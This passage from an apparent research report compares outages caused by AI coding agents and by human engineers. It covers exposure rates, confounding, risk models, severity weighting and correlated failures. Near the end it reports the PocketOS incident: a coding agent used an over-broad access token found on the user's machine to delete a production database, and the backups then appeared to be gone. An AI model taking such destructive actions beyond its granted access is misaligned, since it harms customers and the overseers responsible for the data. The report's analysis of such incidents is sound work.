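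However, the measure is loose. More than half of the files counted as having a later bug, far more than could plausibly have caused serious trouble. The researchers also measured the outcome for each file, not for each pull request. If each file's risk stays about the same however many others are in the pull request, a pull request with more files will still have more faulty files in total. The study does suggest one reason large changes might be dangerous, which is that reviewers give each file less attention. Each additional file reduced the odds that any particular file received a review comment by about 8.7%.

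Amazon Prime Video's data are closer to outages because they cover changes that caused incidents. Kurup's team trained models to identify risky commits and scored them from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of risky commits a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A model given only the amount of change, such as lines added and deleted, scored 0.565, while one given only the structure of the code, including its complexity, scored 0.809. Removing the amount of change from the full model barely changed its score (0.848 without it and 0.846 with it).

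Size did carry some information in that test. About one commit in twenty was risky, so a model that flagged every commit would have scored only about 0.1. But the structure of the code gave the full model nearly all the useful information that size could. The exact scores are uncertain because the data included only 149 risky commits, though the gap between 0.565 and 0.809 is large.

For changes by agents, the number of attempts may be a better warning sign than the number of lines. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared agents' pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days, while those with ten times as much rewriting after the first submission had only 1.3 times the odds. A long series of commits often means that the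 agent or its reviewers had trouble getting the change right, so the number of commits probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than its size.

Together, these studies suggest that risk usually grows with the size of a change, but much less than proportionally. The telephone-switch figures allow a rough estimate for the example. If risk rose steadily between the two ends of that range, each tripling of size would multiply it by about 1.6, and people writing 150-line changes would cause about 8 outages per thousand changes instead of 5. The agents caused 10, which would be about a quarter more than people at the same size, rather than twice as many. The result depends on the growth rate, and if risk were fully proportional to size, the agents would do better than people.

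A company with enough data can avoid this guesswork by comparing changes of similar size, such as those between 100 and 200 lines. Tran and colleagues group changes by size and other factors when they compare outcomes at Google.

Whether to adjust for the size of a change depends on the question. Adjusting makes sense for judging the quality of the code per line, but a company deciding whether to use agents at all should compare the same tasks and let the size vary. Suppose an agent writes a 150-line change for a task that a person would have done neatly in 50 lines. If the extra lines cause more outages, that is a real drawback of using the agent, and adjusting for size would hide it.

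It is also unclear how much safer a company becomes by splitting its changes. Liu and colleagues show that Meta's risk tool recommends smaller, incremental changes when a change has more lines than about 80% of others. This could help, because small changes are easier to review and undo. But the small changes in the studies above were small to begin with, and such changes are often delicate edits to existing code. In the telephone-switch data, altering a single existing line caused an error nearly 5% of the time, compared with 2% for inserting a new one. A 50-line piece of a large new feature may therefore be safer or riskier than a typical 50-line change.

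### Which rates to report together

The best combination is outages per change, outages per completed feature and outages per month of service. A company could lower its rate per change by splitting its work into smaller changes, but its rate per feature would stay the same. It could lower both rates by shipping many easy changes and minor features, but the monthly rate would still show whether users were having more outages. The rate per change should be broken down by size, which makes a separate rate per line unnecessary. The rate per deployment is useful for managing releases, but it depends too much on how many changes are bundled into each deployment to compare authors well.

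Companies should also publish the counts behind the rates, including the total number of lines, so readers can calculate any rate they prefer. If a company has no consistent way to count features, it can report the other two rates. It would then know how risky each change is and how often the service fails, but not whether agents or people deliver the same work with fewer outages.

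## Which human work is a fair baseline?

A comparison that counts the right outages and divides them by the right exposure can still mislead if people and agents do different kinds of work. Suppose each group makes 10,000 changes, but people make mostly risky ones, such as edits to a payment system, while agents make mostly routine ones, such as deleting unused code.

| Work | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
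| Routine | 2 outages in 2,000 changes (0.1%) | 18 outages in 9,000 changes (0.2%) |
| Risky | 80 outages in 8,000 changes (1%) | 20 outages in 1,000 changes (2%) |
| All | 82 outages in 10,000 changes (0.82%) | 38 outages in 10,000 changes (0.38%) |

On each kind of work, agents are twice as likely as people to cause an outage, yet their overall outage rate is less than half the people's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A company that read only the bottom row might give the agents all 8,000 of the people's risky changes. At the agents' rate for risky changes, those would cause 160 outages instead of 80.

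Reversals like this occur in real data on coding agents. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Some of the pull requests credited a co-author, usually a person. Projects merged 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the others, so human help appeared to lower the merge rate. But for four of the five agents, projects merged co-authored pull requests more often. The overall figures showed the opposite because one agent, OpenAI's Codex, produced 65% of the pull requests, had most of them merged and rarely credited a co-author.

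Splitting the data by agent left other differences uncorrected. For GitHub's Copilot, the merge rate was 41 percentage points higher for co-authored pull requests than for those without a co-author. The gap was 36 points within the same project and 24 after adjusting for the number of commits. Among pull requests with several commits, it was under 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only 38 of these had no co-author, so a moderate effect is still possible. The study measured merging and had no human-only group, so it provides no direct evidence about outages. Its results are a good reason to distrust a comparison that corrects for only one difference.

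### The same repositories, period and tasks

The simplest remedy is to compare changes within the same repository, meaning one project's store of code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) did this for 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories, measuring how often they changed test code. With all repositories pooled, 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the rest. In a typical repository, among pull requests of equal size, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%. Pooling hid the gap because agents did more of their work in repositories where pull requests change tests less often.

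The gap also varied a lot between repositories. Agents' pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of them and less often in 114. If outages vary in the same way, a company's overall average could hide a few services where its agents do badly.

Outage rates probably vary between repositories even more than testing does. A bug in a login service can lock out every user, while the same bug in an internal reporting tool may affect nobody outside the company.

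The human and AI changes should also come from the same months. In Milanese and colleagues' data, 40% of the agents' pull requests were from the last two months of a 16-month window. Comparing them with human work from the whole window would mix the effect of who wrote the code with the effects of everything else that changed over that time, including the release system.

Both groups also need the same follow-up. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared how long agents' and people's pull requests took to be merged or closed in 280 repositories. The human data ran eleven months later than the agent data, so Russo applied the earlier cutoff to both. This reclassified 8.1% of the resolved human pull requests as open. The main result was that waiting times varied more between repositories for agents than for people, and the earlier cutoff raised the ratio of the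 variances from 1.39 to 1.76.

Sorting changes by task addresses the problem in the opening example. Tasks differ in difficulty for agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores but only 55.4% of those meant to improve performance. Agents and people also get different tasks. In Pham and Ghaleb's GitHub data, documentation and tests ranked higher among agents' tasks than among people's. A documentation fix is very unlikely to cause an outage, so a group with many such changes will have a low outage rate whoever writes them.

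The task labels must mean the same thing for both groups. Researchers who compare death rates between hospitals call wrongly assuming this the constant risk fallacy. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one diagnosed with stroke and the other with fainting. Adjusting for the diagnosis then makes the comparison worse. The same could happen if agents describe their work as "refactoring" where people would write "bug fix". It would be safer to label each request before anyone starts on it, without knowing who will do the work.

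Narrow categories contain few outages. At Meta's rate of about two outages per thousand changes, a category of 500 changes would contain one on average.

Some categories may also have no agent changes, which can badly distort the comparison. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals. One admits no children and has a death rate 20% higher than the other's for both adults and the elderly. The usual weighted average makes it look 20% better, because the missing children add nothing to its total. If agents never change the payment system, a study should also leave out human changes to it.

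Even a good set of categories doesn't remove all selection bias. An engineer with two bug fixes to hand out may give the agent the easier one, and both will be recorded as bug fixes on the same service. Assigning tasks at random would prevent this.

### Observed and expected outages

A risk model can adjust for many differences at once. It gives each change a probability of causing an outage, based on features such as the service it affects. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of outages to expect from the group:

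outage ratio = observed outages ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability for the first of the n changes, p₂ for the second, and so on. Hospitals use the same method for deaths. In an example from *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, a model gives men in their early sixties with pneumonia a 3% chance of dying in hospital, so a hospital with 200 such patients should expect six deaths.

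In the opening example, 0.1% of people's routine changes and 1% of their risky ones caused outages. At those rates, the agents' changes would have caused 19 outages, 9 from routine changes and 10 from risky ones. They caused 38, so the agents' ratio is 38 ÷ 19 = 2, which is correct.

The result depends on whose changes supply the expected rates. If the company fitted its model to both groups together, it would expect about 92.5 outages from the people and 27.5 from the agents. The ratios of actual to expected outages would be 0.89 for people and 1.38 for agents, so the agents' ratio would be about 1.6 times the people's instead of twice. The gap would shrink because agents made most of the routine changes, so including their outages would raise the expected rate for routine work.

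Two such ratios may not be comparable even when the expected rates come from elsewhere. Nicholl and colleagues describe two hospitals whose death rates match for high-risk patients and also for low-risk patients. Measured against national rates, one hospital scores 105 and the other 112, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. The scores differ only because the hospitals admit the two kinds of patient in different proportions.

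Their solution is to sort all the cases into about ten bands of predicted risk, calculate each hospital's actual rate in each band, and average those rates using the same weights for every hospital. If the two kinds of work in the opening example were the bands, weighted by their shares of all 20,000 changes, the rate would be about 0.5% for people and about 1% for agents. In data from 146 English hospitals, this method and the ordinary ratio gave very similar results, so the choice may not matter much when groups do similar work, but it matters a good deal when one group's work is 90% routine and the other's is 20%.

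### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score is the best-documented model of this kind for software. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe how Meta built an early version:

1. They collected 855,282 changes from one part of the company, dating from January 2022 to May 2023. Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a serious incident. Experts had traced each incident to its cause by hand, whereas most academic studies infer the cause from later bug fixes.
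2. They described each change by about a dozen features, chosen from nearly 100. These included the number of files, the complexity of the code, whether the files had been involved in an earlier incident, whether they belonged to a critical service, and the author's experience.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. They also trained language models to predict incidents from the title, the test plan and the code itself.
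4. They tested the models on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents.

The tenth of changes ranked riskiest by the regression included 27.9% of the changes that caused incidents, compared with 42.3% for the best language model. The score has improved since, and Adams and colleagues give 60% as an example of the share of incident-causing changes included when a tenth of all changes are flagged.

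If the flagged 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, a flagged change has 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 times the average risk. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so an unflagged change has 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44 times the average risk, which makes a flagged change 13.5 times as risky as an unflagged one. If the flagged changes included only 42.3% of those that cause incidents, as with the older model, the ratio would be 6.6. Most flagged changes are still harmless. If two changes in a thousand cause an incident on average, about 12 in a thousand flagged changes do.

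A gap that large can easily outweigh a difference between authors. Suppose agents and people are equally careful, but 5% of the agents' changes and 20% of the people's are in the flagged group. The people's incident rate would then be more than twice the agents'. RADAR's low incident rate reflects this kind of selection.

Companies without Meta's records can train a similar model on public code. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025), in *DRS-OSS*, released one trained and tested on 106,674 commits from 14 Apache Software Foundation projects. The tenth of the test commits that the model rated riskiest contained 50.3% of the commits that introduced bugs. But a model that predicts bugs would not show how many outages to expect.

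The raw output of Meta's early models would not give that number either. Because so few changes cause incidents, Abreu and colleagues removed most of the harmless ones from the training data. As a result, one training example in six had caused an incident, compared with about one in 430 actual changes. The models can still rank changes correctly, which is all Meta needed to decide what to hold back. To use the scores in the formula above, a company would have to recalibrate them, for example by replacing each score with the actual incident rate among changes with similar scores.

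A harder problem is that a model trained on human changes may estimate the risk of an agent's changes poorly. The training data for the early version end in May 2023, more than a year before the agents in these studies began opening pull requests. That version's inputs included how many changes the author had already landed and whether the author had created the file. Some agents work through the account of the developer who started them, so the model would use that person's record. Others have their own accounts, which would have a beginner's record at first and, after a few months of many changes, a record like that of the company's most experienced engineers. If the model gives experienced authors a lower risk, the expected number of outages for the same code could depend on which account submitted it.

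Written descriptions may also mislead a model. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people in the same repositories. A long, tidy description might be a sign that a person took care, but an agent probably writes that way by default.

Suppose a company finds that its agents caused twice as many outages as the model predicted. It can't tell from this ratio whether the agents are worse than people or their tasks were riskier in some way that the model missed. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* explains that hospital researchers use the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing whatever a model leaves unexplained to the quality of care.

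A useful check is to repeat the calculation with a simpler model that uses only facts fixed before anyone wrote the code, such as the service and its history of incidents. This model would predict less accurately, but the author's style, account and wordiness couldn't affect it. If both models give a ratio near 2, the agents are probably worse.

### An average engineer, an expert or a team

The human baseline can be an average engineer, an expert in the code, or a whole team with its reviews and tests. Suppose that, per thousand changes of the same kind, average engineers cause 5 outages, the engineers who built the service cause 3, and agents cause 4. The agents cause fewer outages than the average engineers but more than the experts.

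The right baseline is whoever would otherwise have done the work. If an agent takes over maintenance from the engineers who built a service, the company should compare the agent with those engineers. If it takes over a neglected service whose builders have left, a competent engineer who is new to the code is the fairer comparison.

Expertise probably matters. In a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers, described in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, people using AI for tasks outside their own field planned as well as the experts, but those furthest from the field did 13% worse at carrying out the work. The study didn't measure outages. Meta kept the author's experience among its dozen features, which is more direct evidence, though Abreu and colleagues also chose features for being easy to explain.

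The people who direct agents may not be average developers either. Russo found that owners or members of the project started at least 43.8% of agents' pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. An agent may do better with an expert's instructions than with a newcomer's. A study can correct for this by comparing changes that the same developer made with and without the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that made this comparison for Claude Code, but it measured how often projects merged the changes, not how often the changes caused outages.

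Some work has no human baseline. The O'Reilly article cites Anthropic's finding that 27% of its staff's AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Without AI, such a change would not be made, so it could not cause an outage. A human outage rate therefore doesn't help the company decide whether the change is worth its risk.

### The author or the whole system

A company can compare whole systems, each with its own reviews, tests and release process, or it can try to compare only the authors by putting both groups' code through the same checks. These comparisons can give opposite answers if agents write more faults than people but have checks that catch a larger share of them. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 agent changes contain a serious fault and the agents' checks catch 95% of those, so 2 reach users. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 human changes contain a serious fault, but the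 human teams' checks catch only 80%, so 4 reach users.

The case for comparing whole systems, checks included, is that users encounter only the faults that get through. Companies check code from both groups before shipping it, so the quality of the unchecked code is partly hypothetical. The checks can also differ depending on who wrote the code. An agent can run a test suite fifty times when a person wouldn't, and it would be odd to leave that advantage out of the comparison.

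In practice, the two groups already get different checks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at reviewed pull requests in repositories that had both kinds. Only people reviewed 25.2% of the human-authored ones, compared with 8.1% of the agents'. AI tools did the rest, alone or together with people. Russo found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, against 2.9% of human ones. (People may have read some of them without leaving a trace.)

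The case for isolating the author is that systems change. If the company in the example saw its agents' low outage rate and relaxed their checks to the human standard, the agents' faults reaching users would rise from 2 to 8 per thousand changes. A whole-system figure doesn't reveal this risk. It also doesn't transfer well to a company with the same model but worse tests, and it can credit agents with the benefit of money spent on checking. If the company had spent as much on checking its human-written code, that code might have had the lower outage rate.

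The whole-system comparison is better for a company choosing between two available ways of working, as long as the comparison includes the cost of the checks. Isolating the author is better for choosing between models, and it is essential before removing a safeguard. A company can partly achieve both by recording the faults each check catches as well as those that reach users. This still doesn't isolate the author completely, because people may write less carefully when they know a good reviewer will read their code.

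### Few people now work without AI

All of these comparisons need a human baseline, and people who work without AI are becoming hard to find. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 90% of the nearly 5,000 respondents to DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR attributed these problems mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, though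 it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them worse.

METR concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI on speed. A study of outages would have the same problem, because its AI-free group would be unusual developers doing the tasks where AI helps least. It is hard to guess whether their outage rate would be higher or lower than normal. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might bring back some of the missing developers.

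Existing records don't solve the problem, because the changes they list as human include some AI work. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests in a widely used dataset, in which 5.0% contained an agent's identifier. Unlabelled AI work would come on top of that. Software can't reliably clean up the human group either. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the identifiers and trained detectors to find the agents' commits, at most a third of the commits that the detectors flagged carried an agent label. (Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unlabelled AI code.)

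Another option is to use human changes from before AI tools spread, which are more purely human but come from a different period. At Meta, 0.23% of the changes in Abreu and colleagues' training data caused a serious incident, compared with 0.17% in their test data from July to October 2023. If Meta had introduced agents between the two periods and used the earlier one as its baseline, it would have credited the agents with a fall of about a quarter that they did not cause.

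The most practical baseline is now people who use AI tools but still write or closely direct each change. Most companies have this as their alternative to letting agents work alone, so it is the relevant comparison for that decision. The company should record how much AI each person used. This baseline can't show whether software has become less reliable since AI arrived. If AI tools had doubled everyone's outage rate, agents and AI-assisted engineers could still have identical rates, and the comparison wouldn't show the increase.

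## How should outages of different severity be weighed?

A plain outage rate counts a brief fault in a minor feature the same as a day-long failure of the whole service. Suppose that in one quarter people's changes cause ten outages, each lasting five minutes and affecting a tenth of users, while agents' changes cause one outage that lasts six hours and affects everyone. By count, the people did ten times worse. Measured in full-service minutes (an outage's length in minutes multiplied by the share of users affected), the people's outages total 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5 and the agents' outage totals 360.

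Counting incident records can also overstate the number of outages. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), a study of outages in cloud systems, found that outages had an average of 9.36 incident records each, and a quarter had more than ten. A company should therefore merge records that share a cause before counting outages.

### How companies grade incidents

Companies usually sort incidents into severity levels, often written "SEV", with 1 as the worst. The software company Atlassian describes a short scale in Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels*:

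| Level | Atlassian's description | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| SEV 1 | "A critical incident with very high impact" | All customers lose a service, private data leaks, or customer data is gone |
| SEV 2 | "A major incident with significant impact" | Some customers lose a service, or a core function works badly |
| SEV 3 | "A minor incident with low impact" | Customers have a small problem and a way around it |

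The severity criteria are how many customers lose the service, how essential the function is, and whether any data leaked or disappeared. Duration is not a criterion, so a two-minute failure and a two-day failure are both SEV 1 if they affect all customers. The code-hosting company GitLab has four severity levels. According to its *Incident Management*, staff set the level by the incident's greatest impact and keep that level after the service recovers.

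Companies use these labels to decide how quickly engineers should respond. Atlassian alerts on-call staff at any hour for SEV 1 and SEV 2 but leaves SEV 3 for working hours. This use makes the labels less reliable for research. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, advises engineers to assume the worse level when they are unsure. GitLab tells staff to combine repeated minor incidents into one Severity 2 if they require weekend work. GitLab's *Align severities of incidents and infradev to business impact for escalated customers* describes a change that raises the severity of some incidents "regardless of customer impact", for example when an important customer might leave.

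A study could still use severity labels if someone regraded each incident without knowing who wrote the change. Otherwise engineers who distrust agents might grade the agents' failures more harshly. Defining levels by the percentage of users affected, as PagerDuty advises, would also leave less room for opinion.

### Duration, reach and importance

A better measure multiplies three quantities for each outage:

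weighted harm = duration in minutes × share of users affected × importance of the function

Importance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that users lose everything they came for. A shop might give its checkout a weight of 1 and its product recommendations 0.05. If an outage spreads, the company can add up its stages. At an importance of 1, ten minutes for a tenth of users followed by twenty minutes for everyone comes to 1 + 20 = 21 full-service minutes.

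The importance of the affected service can matter more than the length of the outage. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that the Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025 lasted 13 hours but affected a cost calculator, whereas Amazon's shoppers couldn't use the checkout for six hours in March 2026.

The company can then divide the total by the number of changes, just as it does with outages:

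harm per change = outages per change × average harm per outage

If agents cause half as many outages per change as people do, but each of their outages does three times as much harm, then agents cause 1.5 times as much harm per change.

The importance weights are a matter of judgement, so the company should choose them before it knows which group caused which outages. It should also publish the result with every weight set to 1, so that readers can see whether the choice of weights changes which group looks better.

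The formula also treats an hour-long outage for a tenth of users as equal to a six-minute outage for everyone. Slack's customers reported that interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, so simple multiplication may understate the harm of long outages. If each minute after the tenth counted double, the six-hour outage would score 710 instead of 360, while the ten short ones would still score 5.

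Two other measures are common, and both can reverse the result. In this table, each SEV 1 incident scores 10 points, each SEV 2 scores 3 and each SEV 3 scores 1. A complete outage costs $50,000 a minute during a sale, when the short outages happen, and $500 a minute overnight, when the long one happens.

| Measure | Ten short outages | One long outage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outages | 10 | 1 |
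| Severity points | 30 | 10 |
| Full-service minutes | 5 | 360 |
| Lost sales | $250,000 | $180,000 |

Severity points are easy to calculate from existing records, but they understate large differences. On Atlassian's scale, the short outages are SEV 2 because only some customers lost the service. Measured in minutes, one long outage did 720 times as much harm as one short outage, a wider gap than any ordinary points system allows. *Incident Assessment & Severity Guide for Engineering Teams (+ Cheat Sheet)*, from the monitoring vendor Checkly, suggests scoring incidents from 1 to 3 on each of five dimensions. An incident that affects 6% of users gets the same 2 points for user impact as one that affects 24%.

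Money is the most useful measure for a business decision, and it captures harm that minutes miss. GitLab's *How to help engineers evaluate business risk during emergencies* mentions a bug that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $10 million a minute. A trading program that stays online while placing the wrong orders would score no full-service minutes. But lost sales are hard to estimate, since some customers come back an hour later, and they reflect little of the harm to users of a free service. They also depend on when a fault occurs. For comparing authors, weighted minutes are the better main measure, with money alongside where a company can estimate it.

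### A few outages dominate the total

Most outages are short, but a few last a very long time, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Slides from the computing association USENIX show this pattern at three unnamed companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. A talk hosted by IT Revolution described the same pattern in almost 10,000 incidents from the VOID, a public collection of incident reports.

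*Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a service where half of the outages last under 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts over 10 hours. If the durations follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), the average outage lasts about 69 minutes, and the longest tenth of outages, those over roughly two and a half hours, account for half of all the downtime.

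Users mostly encounter the long outages, because a long outage catches more of them. The average length of the outage that a user runs into is:

length users encounter = average of (duration²) ÷ average duration

In the example this is about six hours, although the company would report an average of just over one hour. (A user who arrives partway through has about three hours left to wait.) Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, therefore objects to "trimmed" averages, which leave out the extremes. The figures are only illustrative, because Brooker chose the log-normal distribution for convenience.

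Average recovery times are unstable when a few outages last far longer than the rest. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about the mean time to resolve incidents, simulated a company with 25 incidents a month and a true average of 15 minutes. The monthly average was under 5 minutes in the first two months, rose to about 12 in the third, fell again, and jumped in the twelfth. A manager would probably have looked for reasons, but nothing about the company had changed. The simulation used a distribution with infinite variance, so real records may be steadier. Still, Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, also used simulations and concluded that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends.

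A comparison of agents and people would have the same problem. With Brooker's milder distribution and 25 outages in each group, the two averages could easily differ by 40 minutes even if both groups had the same true average of 69 minutes. Total harm is just as sensitive to a single long outage. If each group loses 10 full-service minutes across twenty outages, adding one six-hour full outage to one group makes its total 37 times the other's.

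The total still matters because users did lose those six hours. But a company should publish it alongside figures that a single outage affects less, such as the median duration and the number of outages above a fixed threshold (for example, 60 full-service minutes). Each of the worst outages also needs a written account of who or what wrote the change, which checks it passed and what stopped the damage.

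Near misses can provide more evidence about rare disasters. GitLab opens a record for each one and labels it with the severity the incident would have had. If agents have many more SEV 1 near misses than people for the same amount of similar work, that is a warning even when neither group has had an actual SEV 1 incident.

### Do outages from AI code take longer to repair?

Repairs may well be slower when an agent wrote the code, because the engineer who approved it may have to read it properly for the first time. But a rollback can restore the service before anyone understands the fault, so slower repairs would probably prolong outages mainly when rollback fails, as it did with Microsoft's July defect.

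Most of the available figures come from Undo, a vendor of debugging tools, which surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the leaders' estimates that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. Undo benefits if debugging looks like a serious problem. More importantly, the hours include debugging before release, and the survey did not compare outages caused by AI code with those caused by human code.

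In the same survey, 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a misdiagnosis of an issue's root cause. This figure concerns AI used to diagnose problems, regardless of who or what wrote the faulty code. An agent might also speed up diagnosis by searching logs faster than a person can, so AI could slow repairs at one company and speed them up at another.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It found that people carried out about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, so understanding the code fell mostly to someone other than its author. But these files were also changed less often than human-written ones. They may have been more stable, but the study could not rule out that they were used less or that developers avoided them because they were hard to understand. It also did not measure repair time during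 outages.

No independent measurement of repair time seems to separate AI-written changes from human-written ones. Companies could produce one from records they already keep. For each outage, they would need the time to detect it, the time to find the cause and the time to restore service, with rollbacks grouped separately. Undo's report recommends tracking mean time to resolution, but the median would be safer because the durations are so uneven.

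### The same mistake in many services

A company may employ hundreds of programmers but use only one or two AI models. If a model tends to make a particular mistake, it could appear in many services and cause them to fail together.

Take 20 services that each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given month. The company should expect 0.2 outages a month whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, all 20 will practically never fail in the same month. If they all contain the same fault with the same trigger, all 20 will fail together in about one month in a hundred. The outage rate is identical, but the second company has a much worse tail. Its total harm may be higher too, because the services that normally take over from a failed one will also be down. (On the other hand, engineers who find a shared fault may be able to repair every service with the same patch.)

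Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether AI-written programs fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they had coding agents write the same missile-launch decision program from a written specification, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 preliminary tests, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

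Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different coding tools were only slightly less likely to share failures than programs from the same tool. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-tool pairs.

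The main reply is that programs written by people fail together too. Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The 27 programs also failed together far more often than expected by chance. Human teams copy code from each other and build on shared libraries, so one flaw in a popular library can reach every service that uses it.

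AI models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that bugs in AI code often resemble common human errors because models train on human code. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), researchers asked seven models, all now old, to complete code where programmers had previously made mistakes. About 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the programmers' original bugs.

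The reply shows that human failures are not independent either, but it doesn't show that the two groups' failures are equally correlated. The important question for a company is how much worse it is to rely on one model than on several. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models and 224 programming problems. They combined five programs by majority vote, which works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mixture of models, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which ordinary tests are also most likely to miss.

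These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a single model repeats its own mistakes and that using several models only partly helps, but they are weaker evidence about outages. The programs in the experiments all did the same job on the same inputs, while a company's services do different jobs, so the same mistake has fewer chances to recur. Still, many services need the same small pieces of logic, such as code that retries a failed request.

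If one repeated mistake brings down 12 services, a study should add up the harm from all 12 but treat them as a single event when calculating the uncertainty of its result. The outages share a cause, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence against whoever wrote the code. The same rule should apply when the mistake came from a shared library written by a person.

### Data loss and other permanent harm

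An outage's duration measures its harm only if no damage remains once service is restored. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

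Abdelwahab explains how this happened in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required. It used the token to send a delete command to an old interface, which carried out the command immediately. Anyone deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

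Rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records. PocketOS's Crane wrote that three months of reservations had disappeared (Euronews, 2026). The company began to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway then restored the data from backups, and Crane confirmed the recovery two days after the deletion.

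Suppose that Railway had kept no usable backup and PocketOS had restarted with an empty database after an hour. The harm would have been greater because customers would have lost their reservations for good, but the weighted-harm formula would give a lower score, at most 60 full-service minutes compared with up to 1,800 for the 30-hour outage.

Atlassian and GitLab put customer data loss in their top severity class however long the incident lasts. A study should also report permanent harm separately, because no number of minutes of downtime is convincingly equivalent to a lost medical record or a leaked password. For data loss, it should record how much data disappeared, how many people it affected and how much was recovered. The permanent loss is the better measure of harm to customers, but the initial loss is a better guide to the agent's behaviour, because the recovery at PocketOS depended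 on Railway's backups.

How often agents cause data loss is unknown. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), 31.1% of the agent failures that researchers collected from GitHub reports involved data loss, but people are much more likely to report a deleted database than a small bug. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 agent incidents, but only 72 caused harm in real use. Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations or came from vendors' tests. Neither source counts the tasks that agents completed safely, so a rate can't be calculated from either. They also have no matching list of databases that people deleted by mistake.

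Deletions like the one at PocketOS count as AI-caused outages under the middle definition but not the narrow one. A company can make many such deletions reversible. Railway, for example, has extended the 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used, so a customer can now undo the same command.

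## What happens to agents' changes in open-source projects after merging?

Few companies publish the records needed for these comparisons, so most of the research uses public repositories. There, anyone can see who proposed a change, when the project merged it (accepted it into the shared code) and what developers did to it afterwards.

The studies count reverts, follow-up fixes and other signs of trouble, but none measures outages. Many open-source projects are libraries or tools with no live service, so merging a change does not put it into production. If a faulty library later takes down a company's website, any record of the outage will be with that company, not in the library's repository.

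### The AIDev dataset

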